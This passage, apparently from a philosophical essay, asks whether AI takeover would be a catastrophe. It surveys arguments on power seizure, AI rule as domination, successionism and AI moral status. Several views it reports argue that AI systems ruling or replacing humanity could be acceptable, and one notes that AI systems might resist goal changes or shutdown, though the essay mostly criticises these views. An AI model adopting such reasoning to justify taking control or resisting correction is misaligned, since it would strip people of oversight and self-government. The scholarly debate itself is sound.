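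Selection of this kind can mean that an AI system that seizes power has worse values than a person who does, even if AI systems have better values on average. Suppose that nine of ten possible AI systems have values that score 80 and one has values that score 5, for an average of 72.5. Suppose also that eight of ten people score 60 and two score 30, for an average of 54. If only those who score below 40 would seize power, the AI system that took over would score 5 and the person who took over would score 30.

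Davidson then suggests that selection might count less against AI systems, because whether a system seizes power may depend more on its respect for laws and instructions than on how good its other aims are. Developers might fail to teach a system to obey but still teach it to care about people. A takeover would then be strong evidence of disobedience, but weaker evidence that the system would use the future badly.

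Seizing power probably selects for bad traits in humans, and Davidson expects anyone who took over the world to be unusually narcissistic, manipulative or callous. Such a person might also be sadistic or want revenge, which seems less likely in an AI system, and might make enormous mistakes that a more capable system would avoid. But he notes that dictators often harm people to keep power, so a completely secure one might behave better. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that several people there had considered the question before and concluded that a human takeover would probably be better in expectation than an AI takeover.

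The four-step argument could hold even if Davidson is right, because a takeover by a few people is only one way for humans to stay in control. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a permanent dictatorship worth 2, and a 90% chance that humans share power in a future worth 22. The expected value of human control is then 20. An AI takeover worth 5 would be better than the dictatorship, but it would still be worth three-quarters less than human control.

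The answer changes if the effort to prevent an AI takeover makes a dictatorship more likely. For example, a government might put every advanced AI system under the control of a single office, and whoever ran that office could become impossible to remove. If this raised the chance of dictatorship to 80%, human control would be worth only 6, and an AI takeover would reduce that value by a sixth.

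## The argument that being ruled is a loss even under good rulers

Suppose the AI systems in charge are kind and competent, nobody is hungry or afraid, and the future contains as much happiness as humans could have given it. The argument from wasted value then gives no reason to regret the loss of control, but many people feel that something would still be missing, perhaps freedom, a say in the decisions that bind them, or anything worth doing.

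### Freedom as non-domination

A slave in ancient Rome with an easygoing master might have spent whole days as he pleased. He was still a slave, because he needed his master's permission, even if he always got it. Republican philosophers, named after the Roman republic, conclude that being left alone isn't enough for freedom. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies this idea to AI, explains that these philosophers revived it because Isaiah Berlin's distinction between negative and positive liberty seemed to overlook this kind of unfreedom.

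In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), the philosopher Philip Pettit first defines domination in terms of a single choice. Someone interferes in a person's choice by removing an option, replacing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do so. Someone dominates the person in that choice if they can interfere more or less at will, whether or not they do. Suppose an employer could fire a worker for speaking about the government but lets her say what she likes at election time. In Pettit's terms, she has latitude but not liberty.

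Pettit thinks a free person needs security in the "basic liberties", such as speaking, moving house and making contracts, but not in every choice. Citizens must have this security equally, and enough of it to pass the "eyeball test", which means they can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Law can interfere with people without dominating them, as long as they share control over the state that makes it.

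### Sparrow's argument

In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky said of future machines, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, uses Pettit's account to explain why that would not be lucky:

1. A being that can interfere in people's choices at will dominates them, even if it never does so.
2. A benevolent superintelligence would be able to interfere in people's choices at will.
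3. So people living under it would be unfree.

People who work on making AI friendly can't easily deny the second premise. They think friendliness matters so much because they expect nothing else would stop a superintelligence from doing as it liked.

Sparrow considers several ways an AI might rule without taking away people's freedom, and finds each inadequate. If the AI interfered only for people's own good, he argues, it would still be a dictator, though a benevolent one. It might instead ask people what they wanted and then do it. Sparrow replies that a government that consults its citizens is compatible with their freedom only because they could overthrow it if it stopped listening. Finally, the AI's makers might guarantee that it would never want to harm anyone. He argues that people would still be subject to its will, because it could harm them if it wanted to.

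Sparrow doubts that anyone could build an AI whose design makes harmful desires impossible, or that such an AI would count as an agent. The second doubt matters because only agents can dominate. A storm can ruin people's plans, but it has no choice about doing so. In *Automatic Authorities*, Seth Lazar (2024) proposes a rough test by which a system very likely has power over people if it can substantially affect them, could do otherwise, and isn't under another agent's effective control. Most imaginable ruling superintelligences would pass, but one that could never do otherwise might be more like a helpful natural force.

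The first premise is more doubtful. Pettit's critics have pointed out that a large enough group of anyone's neighbours could enslave them by acting together. If the mere possibility of interference makes people unfree, nobody has ever been free. Pettit can answer that he asks only for adequate security, and that social norms sometimes provide it. A rich man may leave his poorer neighbours alone because everyone would despise him otherwise. But if shame can make a rich man's power compatible with his neighbours' freedom, something similar might restrain an AI. Sparrow therefore has to show that nothing except a superintelligence's own wishes would restrain it. That is plausible if there is a single system with no equals, but less so if there are many such systems.

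Niko Kolodny, whose work Pettit discusses, gives a different account of what is wrong with being ruled. He thinks people object most clearly to being another person's inferior, which he holds can happen only between human beings. Rule by a machine might then lack one of the worst features of rule by a king. But Kolodny allows that subjection to an "alien power" can also be objectionable.

### Would it be wrong to want a God?

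Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, points out that Sparrow's reasoning would apply equally well to God. An all-powerful God could interfere in anyone's life, and nobody could overthrow him or look him in the eye as an equal. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's premises should therefore hope that there is no God, however good he might be. Some atheists, such as Christopher Hitchens, have hoped this for much the same reason, but many people who value freedom would be glad if God existed.

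Luck rejects the idea that people should want as much freedom as possible. He imagines that humans, corrupted by luxury, decide to attack every civilisation that might one day threaten them. In one version, their friendly AI can't act against their wishes, and they destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In another, the AI prevents the attack. Luck considers the second future better, even though the AI dominates humanity in it. He concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, which allows a ruler to interfere only when interference is right.

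This story doesn't justify a power to interfere in everything, since a power to stop wars of conquest would have been enough. But it does create a problem for Sparrow, because sometimes humanity ought to be stopped, and anything able to stop a determined humanity has to be beyond its control to that extent. Luck doesn't claim that a friendly AI would be a suitable ruler, and isn't confident that it would be.

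### Decisions that nobody can question

John Danaher, another Irish philosopher, raised a different complaint in his 2016 paper "The Threat of Algocracy". He used "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit what people can do. Such a system might make better decisions than officials do, but by methods that citizens could neither understand nor take part in. Danaher thought this would threaten the system's legitimacy, or right to govern, and doubted that people could easily resist the trend or adapt to it.

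Lazar (2022) argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that reasonably competent members of a community must be able to work out that whoever governs them does so legitimately and with proper authority. Good aims alone don't meet this requirement. Lazar defends it by appealing to individual liberty, equality and collective self-determination. By liberty he means protection from wrongful interference and the risk of it, so his argument could succeed even if Pettit is wrong about freedom.

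Suppose an AI government closes a town's maternity ward, and the residents ask why. If the reasons are secret, the government could publish them. If nobody yet has the tools to read them, engineers might develop some. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, distinguishes these cases from a third, in which the full reasoning is available but no human mind can follow it. He thinks only the third would be a lasting obstacle to legitimacy, and that we should expect it from a system that governs better than people because it can think in ways they can't.

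A patient can judge a surgeon by their record without following their reasoning. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz defended authority in a similar way, arguing that an authority is legitimate if people do better at what they already have reason to do by following it than by deciding for themselves. Rost considers this the most promising defence of AI rule but sees two difficulties. A superintelligence would change so much that nobody could tell how things would have gone without it, and it could influence the statistics by which people judged it.

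He contrasts this with central banks, which most voters don't understand either. Legislators can still check whether inflation is on target, question the governor and eventually appoint someone else. Even if the bank explains itself badly, they can still check inflation and replace the governor. With a superintelligence, all three checks would depend on overseers who could judge its performance, so they would tend to fail together.

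This may be too pessimistic, since checking an answer, such as a crossword solution, is often much easier than finding it. Many political choices also come down to trade-offs that people can understand. The AI could tell the residents that closing their ward would save ten babies a year elsewhere but make forty mothers give birth in ambulances. They might not be able to check the numbers, but they could dispute whether the trade-off was fair. However, even a clear explanation would not settle whether their objection could change anything.

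People also need to notice when they share a complaint. *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025), a commentary on personalised AI advisers, warns that these may turn injustices into personal challenges. If a landlord doubles everyone's rent, each tenant might get excellent advice on budgeting, and nobody would think to organise the others. The commentary's remedies include giving priority to non-domination and keeping the advisers' norms open to public challenge.

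### What would be left to do

In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), Danaher welcomes the end of most paid work but worries that automation will cut the link between what people do and the good things that happen in the world. A biologist who finds a cure after ten years of searching has achieved something. If an AI system could have supplied the cure on the first day, her ten years look more like a hobby.

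Bostrom goes further in *Deep Utopia* (2024), imagining a world in which even leisure has lost its practical purpose. Nobody needs to exercise, because a pill has the same effect, and nobody needs to shop, because a machine can predict what they would like more accurately than they can. Parents may wonder whether to bring up their own children when a robot would do it more patiently.

Both books propose games as part of an answer. The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles", and people could invent as many of these as they want in a world that has solved its problems. Climbers still queue to walk up Everest even though a helicopter landed on the summit in 2005. Some tasks also need a particular person. If a man promised his mother that he would look after her garden, a better gardener can't keep the promise for him.

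These answers seem good enough for most of what most people do. Few people have ever cured a disease, and many find their lives worthwhile because of friends, children and small projects. But people would lose the chance to do something difficult that others needed. That would be a serious loss for those who live for it, though perhaps the cures would justify it.

This argument is about how capable AI systems are, and only indirectly about whether they rule. A superintelligence that obeyed every human instruction would also make the biologist redundant. Losing control would add to this loss only where part of what people want is to do the task themselves. Politics is probably the best example. When a town argues for three years about whether to build a bridge, the residents may want to make the decision themselves as well as get it right. If AI systems governed, people could still climb mountains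 and keep gardens, but their arguments about the bridge would no longer settle whether to build it.

### If only welfare matters

A classical utilitarian would say that nothing is missing if everyone is as happy as they could be. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* takes a cheerful view of this kind, predicting that life among companies run by superintelligent machines will be much as it is now, only "better", with cheap goods and more leisure. It also expects the machines to be motivated to serve people "at least for a while", a qualification that would alarm republicans.

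The utilitarian can explain why people feel that something is missing even under a good master. Masters have usually abused their power, so people have learned to dread having one. When a philosopher asks them to imagine a master who will never abuse it, they still feel the dread, although the reason for it is gone. This is a powerful reply, and it is hard to rebut with examples from history because no real master was so reliable.

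Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, argues that even if an artificial general intelligence really did act in humanity's best interests, people would still suffer a harm "for which no reward can adequately compensate". He tries to support this with the example of the "happy slave". American slave-owners claimed that their slaves were content. Krook replies that people deprived of their freedom can't truly be happy, and cites Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and wrote that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy.

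Douglass was right about the plantations, but this doesn't help Krook's argument. If slaves can't be happy, a utilitarian can condemn slavery for making people unhappy. To show that autonomy matters in addition to welfare, Krook needs a case in which welfare is intact. Krook's other example, the singer Britney Spears, has the same problem. She lived under a conservatorship from 2008 to 2021, with her father in charge of her money and much of her life. She told a judge, "I just want my life back." But she was plainly miserable, and it is far from clear that the arrangement served her interests.

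Norway's union with Sweden may be a better example, since it was mild for foreign rule. Norwegians had their own constitution and parliament but shared a king and a foreign policy with the Swedes. In an August 1905 referendum, they voted 368,208 to 184 to end the union. They had practical grievances, especially about who represented their merchant ships abroad, but those alone can't explain the result. It suggests that people want to govern themselves even when nobody is treating them badly. It doesn't show how much they would give up to do so, because Norway lost very little by leaving.

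### Children, patients and voters

Parents control their children's lives, and few people think they should stop. Luck cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that children can't get the care and intimacy they need unless their parents have some power to interfere at will. She thinks parents should dominate their children as little as possible, but not stop altogether. If a superintelligence is as far above adults as adults are above six-year-olds, adults might need the same kind of care.

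Parents and doctors don't hold permanent power that no one can remove. Children grow up, and good parents prepare them for it. Courts can also remove a child from parents who abuse their power. Patients generally consent to treatment and can refuse it or see another doctor. Knowing more also doesn't give anyone a right to be obeyed. A paediatrician knows far more about children's health than most mothers do, but she has no right to set their children's bedtimes. The American philosopher David Estlund calls the mistake of inferring authority from expertise the "expert/boss fallacy".

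Superior knowledge sometimes justifies taking a particular choice away from people. In a study that Krook cites, insurance claims for injuries were 92% lower for Waymo's self-driving cars than for human drivers, so there may eventually be a good case for banning human driving. Krook also imagines a car that refuses to take its owner to her best friend's birthday party because it is raining. Many people would accept the ban but resent the refusal. The owner can judge how much the party matters to her, but the car has already decided, so she can't discuss the risk with it.

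Another objection is that people already live under governments they barely influence. For someone in North Korea, kind AI rulers might bring much more freedom and no loss of influence. But people under a dictatorship can sometimes bring it down together, as East Germans did in 1989. They would lose that chance under rulers nobody could remove.

### A ruler with a constitution

Putting an AI ruler under a constitution might give people the benefits of its rule without the domination. Rost examines a fairly generous version of this idea, in which a superintelligence has authority over a limited area, such as treaty compliance. Human governments keep all other powers, can suspend or dissolve its role, and must renew its mandate periodically. He assumes that the system at least tries to do its job.

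He concludes that the system would still dominate people, because their right to override it might not work in practice. The limits on it might also weaken without any rebellion. Each time the system did well, a legislature would have a sensible reason to give it another task. In an emergency, the system might act outside its mandate and do so well that everyone forgave it.

Rost admits that such a ruler might seem certain to fail a test built from democratic theory, but replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same test. He also mentions that several superintelligences with different aims might check one another. Bales similarly suggests that AI systems that cared about people might build institutions to limit what the others could do to them.

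People would be much safer under such an arrangement, but it isn't clear that they would be free. Russian serfs sometimes hoped that the tsar would protect them from their landlords. When he did, they were better off, but they still depended on somebody they couldn't control. Humans would be in a different position if they could use the institutions themselves, as a citizen can by suing a minister.

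If people really could dismiss the AI system, it would be their delegate, and Sparrow's second premise would be false. His argument therefore applies only to AI systems that people can't dismiss.

### The Culture

Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, published from *Consider Phlebas* in 1987 to *The Hydrogen Sonata* in 2012, describe what may be the most attractive machine-run society in fiction. Vast artificial intelligences called Minds manage its ships and artificial worlds. The human inhabitants live for centuries, have no money and hardly any laws, and can do almost anything they like. Some volunteer for dangerous missions to other civilisations. Banks said openly that he would have liked to live in the Culture.

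He also showed how much the Minds could do to people. In *The Player of Games* (1988), a master of board games called Gurgeh is bored with his perfect life. A drone tempts him to cheat in a match, then uses a recording of it to blackmail him into a mission to a cruel empire. He understands only much later that he was there to help bring the empire down. Pettit holds that people can be dominated without realising it, as Gurgeh is for most of the book, while he thinks he is making his own choices.

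The Minds could also read people's thoughts, but by convention they don't. In *Excession* (1996), one ship breaks the convention and the other Minds shun it. Pettit thinks this sort of social pressure can sometimes make people secure. But the humans have to rely on the Minds to disapprove of one another, and would have no way to stop them if they all changed their attitude to privacy.

By Sparrow's standard, the humans of the Culture are pets. Yet they have far more control over their own lives, including their bodies, work and where they live, than almost anyone alive today. They can also leave, and whole groups have done so. They therefore have personal autonomy without collective self-government. Krook's AGI tells people whom to marry and what to eat, but AI rulers needn't do that. Someone who cares mainly about personal autonomy might choose the Culture over any human country.

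Many readers of Iain M. Banks's Culture novels would move to the Culture tomorrow, even though AIs called Minds run it. That is some evidence that they don't value self-government above everything else in life combined. It isn't conclusive, because readers can see in the novels that the Minds' goodwill lasts, and nobody considering real AI rulers would have that assurance.

### Two regents

Two kings die on the same day, and each leaves a six-year-old heir. Both regents govern wisely and treat the boys well. When the heirs turn eighteen, one regent steps down. The other stays, because he is still the better ruler, and he goes on governing wisely until he dies. (The subjects have no say in either kingdom, so it is best to think of each heir as standing for a whole people.)

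The kingdoms are equally well run for the first twelve years, and the second may be better run afterwards. If only welfare mattered, the second regent would have done nothing wrong. Yet most people would probably think he had taken something from the heir, even if the heir lived happily in the palace. Also, if being the better ruler justifies staying on, a regent who keeps improving can stay for ever.

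According to Chinese tradition, the Duke of Zhou governed for his young nephew King Cheng for seven years and then handed power to him. In ninth-century Japan, by contrast, the Fujiwara family began as regents for child emperors and later created a regency for adult emperors too.

If nobody could have made the first regent step down, Pettit would have to say that the regent dominated the heir until he gave up power. That seems right, but the domination was temporary and had a purpose. A benevolent AI that ruled for a century, taught people to govern themselves well and then withdrew might leave humanity better off and freer than before. The second regent's rule is closer to lock-in.

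It matters who decides when the heir is ready. Rost uses the example of Cincinnatus, whom the Romans made dictator in 458 BC. He dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned at once. But his term had a legal limit of six months, and other Romans could have punished him for ignoring it. An AI regent under no such pressure would be the judge of whether it should step down. The heir might also never become ready without practice. Krook cites a Microsoft survey of 319 office workers and other professionals, in which those with more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking. Self-reports are weak evidence of lost skill, but if a regent did all the thinking, the heir might become unable to rule, which would make the regent's reason for staying true.

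### How much self-government would have to be worth

Even if Sparrow is right that people would be unfree, their loss might not be an existential catastrophe. By Greaves's test, it would have to be a large fraction of the future's expected value, such as more than 50% or 90%. Suppose a future in which humans govern themselves is worth 100, and that this is the sum of the value of welfare and the value of self-government. AI rulers would preserve the value of welfare but remove that of self-government.

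| Value from welfare | Value from self-government | Welfare under AI rule | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| 40 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 40 | 60 | 60 | 40% |
| 5 | 95 | 5 | 95% |

Self-government would have to be worth more than everything else combined to pass the 50% test, and more than nine times everything else combined to pass the 90% test. In the third row, the AI rulers make people's lives 50% better, and the loss falls below half.

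Someone who answers yes must also think that the value of self-government grows with the size of the future. If self-government were one large good that humanity either had or lacked, it would matter little compared with the welfare of 10<sup>16</sup> people. Its absence must therefore be a loss to each life or generation, or make happiness itself worth much less.

One way to test this is to ask how many years of life people would exchange for it. In the second row, life under AI rule is worth 40% as much as life in a self-governing world. Someone who agreed would be indifferent between 80 years under kind AI rulers and 32 equally comfortable years among people who governed themselves. In the last row, the figure is four years. Some people might accept 32, but it is hard to believe that many would accept four. (The test isn't perfect, because someone could think self-government immensely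 important for humanity without wanting to die young for it.)

The self-governing future also has to be likely. If humans who kept control had only a 50% chance of governing themselves, and would otherwise live comfortably under human dictators, the second row's future would be worth 70 on average instead of 100. The loss from AI rule would then be 30 out of 70, or about 43%.

Krook would avoid these calculations, since he thinks no reward can make up for the loss of autonomy. Taken literally, that makes almost any permanent AI rule a catastrophe. But most of his examples concern personal autonomy, which people in the Culture have plenty of, so he would need a further argument that nothing can make up for the loss of collective self-government either. Sparrow takes a less absolute view. He thinks people have strong reason to stop research that might lead to superintelligence, but he accepts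 that in some circumstances they should agree to become an AI's pets.

Peoples have weighed self-government very differently. In 1995, ninety years after Norway's vote, about three-quarters of voters in Bermuda rejected independence. Bermuda was a prosperous British territory that already ran most of its own affairs, and its voters may have valued self-government less than the Norwegians did, or felt that they had enough of it. But Bermudians can hold another referendum if they change their minds, an option people would not have after accepting permanent AI rule.

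## Whether worthy successors would make the outcome acceptable

Some people, now known as successionists, would accept the end of human control even if the new rulers did nothing for humans. They compare AI systems to children, who outlive their parents and run things in their own way, and few parents regard that as a tragedy. Successionists disagree about whether humans should die out, merge with machines or live on without much influence, but they think a civilisation led by machines could be better than one led by people.

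### Mind children

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the comparison famous in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He expected intelligent machines to work for people at first and then leave to seek their own fortunes, while humanity would "silently fade away" like an elderly parent. He thought little would be lost, because the machines could remember almost everything about their makers. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (Kulveit, 2025) quotes him calling such machines "ourselves in more potent form".

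Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, thinks people should prepare for succession because they can't prevent it. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave an argument in four steps:

1. No government or organisation can decide for humanity as a whole how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
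3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

The conclusion is that power will pass to AI systems, or to humans who have used AI to enhance themselves. The fourth step is the least secure, because highly intelligent people, such as physics professors, don't rule the world. But the gap between a superintelligence and people might be more like the gap between people and gorillas. Even if all four steps are right, they show only that succession will happen, not that it would be acceptable.

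Sutton accepts that succession could go well or badly, but he welcomes it for separate reasons. He sees designed minds as the fourth great stage of the universe, after dust, stars and life, and thinks people can choose whether to regard them as offspring and be proud of them. Patel replied that Nazis were human too, so being related to the next generation is no reason to trust it with power. In his February 2026 talk *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) still urged people to embrace AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

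Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, is more selective. He wants a "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond humans that people would want it to replace them. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a symposium he held in New York in September 2025, attended by staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further, he asked, shouldn't people let it?

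A gentler version of this view doesn't require humans to step aside. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that doing so could give human lives more meaning, partly because human-like lives would then continue after ours.

### Shiller's argument for replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues that humans should bring about their own extinction and leave the Earth's resources to artificial beings with better lives. This goes further than Harari's scenario, in which people survive, but most of his reasons would also support giving up control. His argument runs roughly as follows:

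1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble human minds in every way that matters morally, including consciousness.
2. They will be able to leave out human weaknesses such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy, so these beings could live much better lives than humans do.
3. The land, energy and materials that support human lives would do more good supporting artificial ones.
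4. When people can greatly improve the wellbeing of future generations at comparatively little cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who those generations are.
5. Humanity could die out at comparatively little cost to the people alive at the time.
6. So humans should allow artificial beings to replace them.

Shiller defends the fourth premise by starting from a duty that most people accept, which is not to ruin the climate in order to be slightly richer now. The people who suffered as a result would owe their existence to that decision, so the duty can't rest on harm to particular people. It seems to be a duty not to choose the worse of two futures. Shiller sees no good reason why we would have a duty not to make the future worse but no duty to make it better.

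He doesn't want anyone to be killed or forced. Each generation could instead have fewer children, and the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He calls this the "good and decent" thing to do, but leaves open whether people would be obliged to do it.

If imperfections like failure and heartbreak give human life its depth, Shiller argues, designers could build the right amount of them into artificial lives. He adds that evolution is unlikely to have given humans exactly that amount. Parents don't teach their children to manage money badly so that the children will later appreciate being solvent. He also doesn't think improving humans would be as good as replacing them, because human bodies are hard to repair and feeding them takes a lot of land. For those who value humans for the variety they add, he suggests keeping a few small communities of them.

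The fifth premise seems the weakest. Many people want grandchildren or want humanity to continue, so extinction would still be a substantial loss to them even if kind machines made their old age comfortable. The fourth premise also seems too demanding. Suppose children in one country grew up much happier than those in the country next door, and nothing could close the gap. Hardly anyone would conclude that the less happy nation should stop having children and leave its land to its neighbours. Shiller could answer that the gap between humans and artificial beings would be far larger, but a larger gap would probably not make the less happy nation feel any more obliged to disappear.

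He admits that his argument could be read as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. Many readers will take it that way.

### Speciesism and the human prejudice

Shiller suspects that people resist his conclusion because of bias. People are attached to their own sex, race and species, and he thinks they should try to set this attachment aside. Richard Ryder, a British psychologist, coined the word "speciesism" in 1970 for discrimination based on species, and the philosopher Peter Singer popularized it through his work on animals. Singer argued that if a pig and a person feel the same pain, the pig's pain matters just as much. According to Vox, Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of speciesism in 2015 because Musk didn't want digital minds to take over.

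The word covers two attitudes. The first is thinking that some beings' suffering matters less because of what they are. Someone who dismissed an AI system's suffering because the system was made of silicon would be making much the same mistake as someone who ignored the pig's pain. The second is wanting humans to continue and to keep a say in their future, which doesn't require thinking that anyone else's suffering matters less. A Welsh speaker can want Welsh to survive without thinking that English speakers feel less pain.

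The English philosopher Bernard Williams defended the second attitude in "The Human Prejudice", an essay published posthumously in 2006. He argued that the universe has no point of view from which humans are important or unimportant. Things matter only to someone, and it isn't surprising that humans matter to humans. People who favour humanity therefore aren't falsely claiming that it is important to the universe.

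Williams imagined wise and fair-minded aliens who studied humanity and concluded that the universe would be better without it. Some humans might find the aliens' reasoning sound and want to help them. He thought the right question to ask those people was, "Which side are you on?"

This is a good reply to Faggella, who told his audience to put "cosmic questions" ahead of moral aspirations tied to human chromosomes. Its obvious weakness is that a racist could also ask which side people were on. Williams thought the cases differed because "he's a human being" is an ordinary, respectable reason for saving someone, while "he's white" would sound so absurd that racists usually invent other reasons, such as a false belief that the other group is stupid or dangerous. Singer's supporters answer that a reason can sound respectable merely because nearly everyone shares the prejudice behind it, as "he's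 one of us" often has.

Even if Williams is right, loyalty has limits. A father may save his own daughter from a fire before a stranger's child, but he may not take a stranger's kidney to save her. If AI systems were conscious, they would matter to themselves as humans matter to humans, and could ask one another which side they were on. Williams's argument would allow people to refuse to step aside, but it wouldn't settle what they owed those systems.

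### What living people could still claim

People have claims to their lives, homes and political rights, and they keep those claims even if someone better could take their place. If a council evicted a family because a happier one would enjoy the house more, the evicted family would have a complaint. Shiller's ban on force respects these claims, and Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary "rather than imposed on people".

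Voluntary succession may be rare, though. Kulveit writes that most people want their children to inherit the future, so succession would mainly have to come about by force or trickery. It could also come about through low birth rates, without either. In 2024 South Korean women were having about 0.75 children each. If that rate never changed, each generation would be little more than a third the size of the one before, and after five generations a country of 52 million people would have about 300,000.

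Free choices can together lead to an outcome that hardly anyone wants. South Koreans who have no children, for example, aren't choosing to end Korea. Many of them say they would like a family but can't afford a suitable home, and the government has spent enormous sums trying to raise the birth rate.

### Whether anybody would be there

Nearly all of this assumes that the successors would be conscious. If they weren't, the result would be what Bostrom called "a Disneyland without children" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, a rich civilisation with nobody to enjoy it. One researcher from a major AI company told a Vox reporter that human extinction would be all right because AI systems had learned from human writing, so the human spirit would live on in them. A library that nobody could enter would also meet that standard, which doesn't require anyone to be conscious.

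Shiller takes artificial consciousness for granted but sketches an argument for it in a note. If neurons produce human behaviour, and artificial parts can do what neurons do, then a system with those parts in the right arrangement would behave like a person, and it would be natural to think the system had experiences too. The argument is most persuasive for a machine that closely copies a brain. Current language models learn from text in which people describe their feelings, so we could expect them to describe feelings whether or not they had any. Shiller considers it "very reasonable" to doubt that people could ever know whether an artificial mind was conscious.

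Even people who think conscious successors would be far better than humans have reason to find out whether the successors would be conscious before handing over. Suppose a human future is worth 100, and a successor civilisation would be worth 1,000 if it were conscious and nothing if it weren't. With a 50% chance of consciousness, replacing humanity at once has an expected value of 500, which is more than the human future is worth. But if a century of research would settle the question, people could wait and hand over only if the answer was yes. That has an expected value of 550, and a century's delay hardly matters over millions of years. Waiting is therefore better unless it carries more than about a 9% risk of losing everything. If research would never settle the question, the cases for waiting and for replacing people with something that might feel nothing are both weaker.

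Consciousness also doesn't distinguish the successors people intend from those they don't, since a system that disobeyed its makers might be just as conscious as one that obeyed them. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, an essay on the EA Forum, suggests that people expect little value from misaligned systems partly because they picture a machine obsessed with paperclips. But being conscious wouldn't ensure that a misaligned system did anything worthwhile with the galaxy.

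### Why the idea might spread even if it is false

Jan Kulveit, the lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks successionism is false and dangerous, but his 2025 essay mostly explains why people might find it attractive. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could end in disaster, and also want to think of themselves as good. The thought of becoming obsolete is sad, and extinction is frightening. Successionism relieves these tensions because, in its story, the engineers are heroes, history is on their side, and the ending is happy. Kulveit expects such ideas to spread for that reason, whether or not they are true.

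A commenter on *The Memetics of AI Successionism* objected that one could say the same about nearly any belief. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that people enjoy worrying about AI because it makes them feel they know a momentous secret, but that doesn't make the worry mistaken. Kulveit answered that questions about value are so hard that clever people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost anything, and that they tend to choose reasons that suit what they already wanted to believe. He added that almost no philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he was discussing.

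The commenter is right that Kulveit's explanation can't refute Shiller's argument, because the truth of its premises doesn't depend on who finds them comforting. The explanation is more useful as a warning to people who profit from building AI and have recently come to believe that it would be good for AI to replace humans.

### Sharing the world

In a 2018 post, Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who later founded the Alignment Research Center, disagreed with people who would be happy for humanity's AI descendants whatever they chose to do. But he also thought that an AI could be a good successor even if it was unaligned, in the sense of not trying to do what its makers wanted. As *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* summarises his view, such an AI might be valuable by human standards as well as its own.

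He illustrated this with a scheme he called implausible. Researchers would simulate the Earth, wait for evolution to produce a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours, and give that civilisation control of the real world. Its members would have their own aims, but they might be decent, as people might be if given the same chance. The scheme has a serious moral problem that is easy to miss. Evolution would also produce hunger, disease and war, and the simulated creatures, if conscious, would suffer through all of it.

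In "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" (2021), Carl Shulman and Bostrom consider what humans and AI systems would owe one another if both were moral patients. Digital minds might get far more happiness than people from the same resources, and they could copy themselves. If 1,000 of them doubled their numbers every day, they would outnumber all eight billion humans on the 23rd day, and equal votes for everyone would give them control of the government.

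Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing resources: everything to humans, everything to digital minds, or 99.99% to digital minds and 0.01% to humans. The third is almost perfect for someone who wants as much happiness as possible. It might also satisfy most people, since in an economy a million times larger than today's, 0.01% would be a hundred times what humans have now.

That compromise is about wealth, though, and people with a hundred times today's wealth could still have no say in decisions. One way to divide power between groups of very different sizes is to reserve seats in parliament, as New Zealand has done for Māori since 1867, though for most of that time Māori had fewer seats than their share of the population would have given them. Humans might similarly keep a guaranteed voice, or full control of the Earth, however many digital minds there were, but they would need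 some way to enforce either arrangement.

Carlsmith's essay series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI* (2024) is about the attitude people should take to such beings. He discusses Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers living among grizzly bears in Alaska and treated them as friends, until a bear killed and ate him in 2003. Carlsmith admires Treadwell's gentleness towards creatures so unlike himself and doesn't think people should stop caring about the bears because of his death, but caring about them is not a reason to live among them. He wants people to be gentle towards AI systems, and to extend to them some of the tolerance that lets humans with different values live together, without assuming that the systems will be gentle in return.

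Bradley and Saad (2024), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if people create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely difficult to keep humanity safe from them without mistreating them. Changing a system's goals and shutting it down when it resists are sensible precautions with a machine, but would be alarming ways to treat a person. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton thinks that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be wrong. That is a strong point if they can suffer, but it doesn't follow that they should take over from humans. Abolishing slavery gave former slaves a claim to citizenship without requiring anyone else to give up the vote. People could also avoid the problem by not building such systems until they knew how to treat them.

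### Chosen and unchosen successors

Carlsmith's argument about catastrophe doesn't cover cases in which people knowingly choose to share power. It isn't obvious why the choice should matter so much, since the same successor would presumably do the same things with the galaxy either way.

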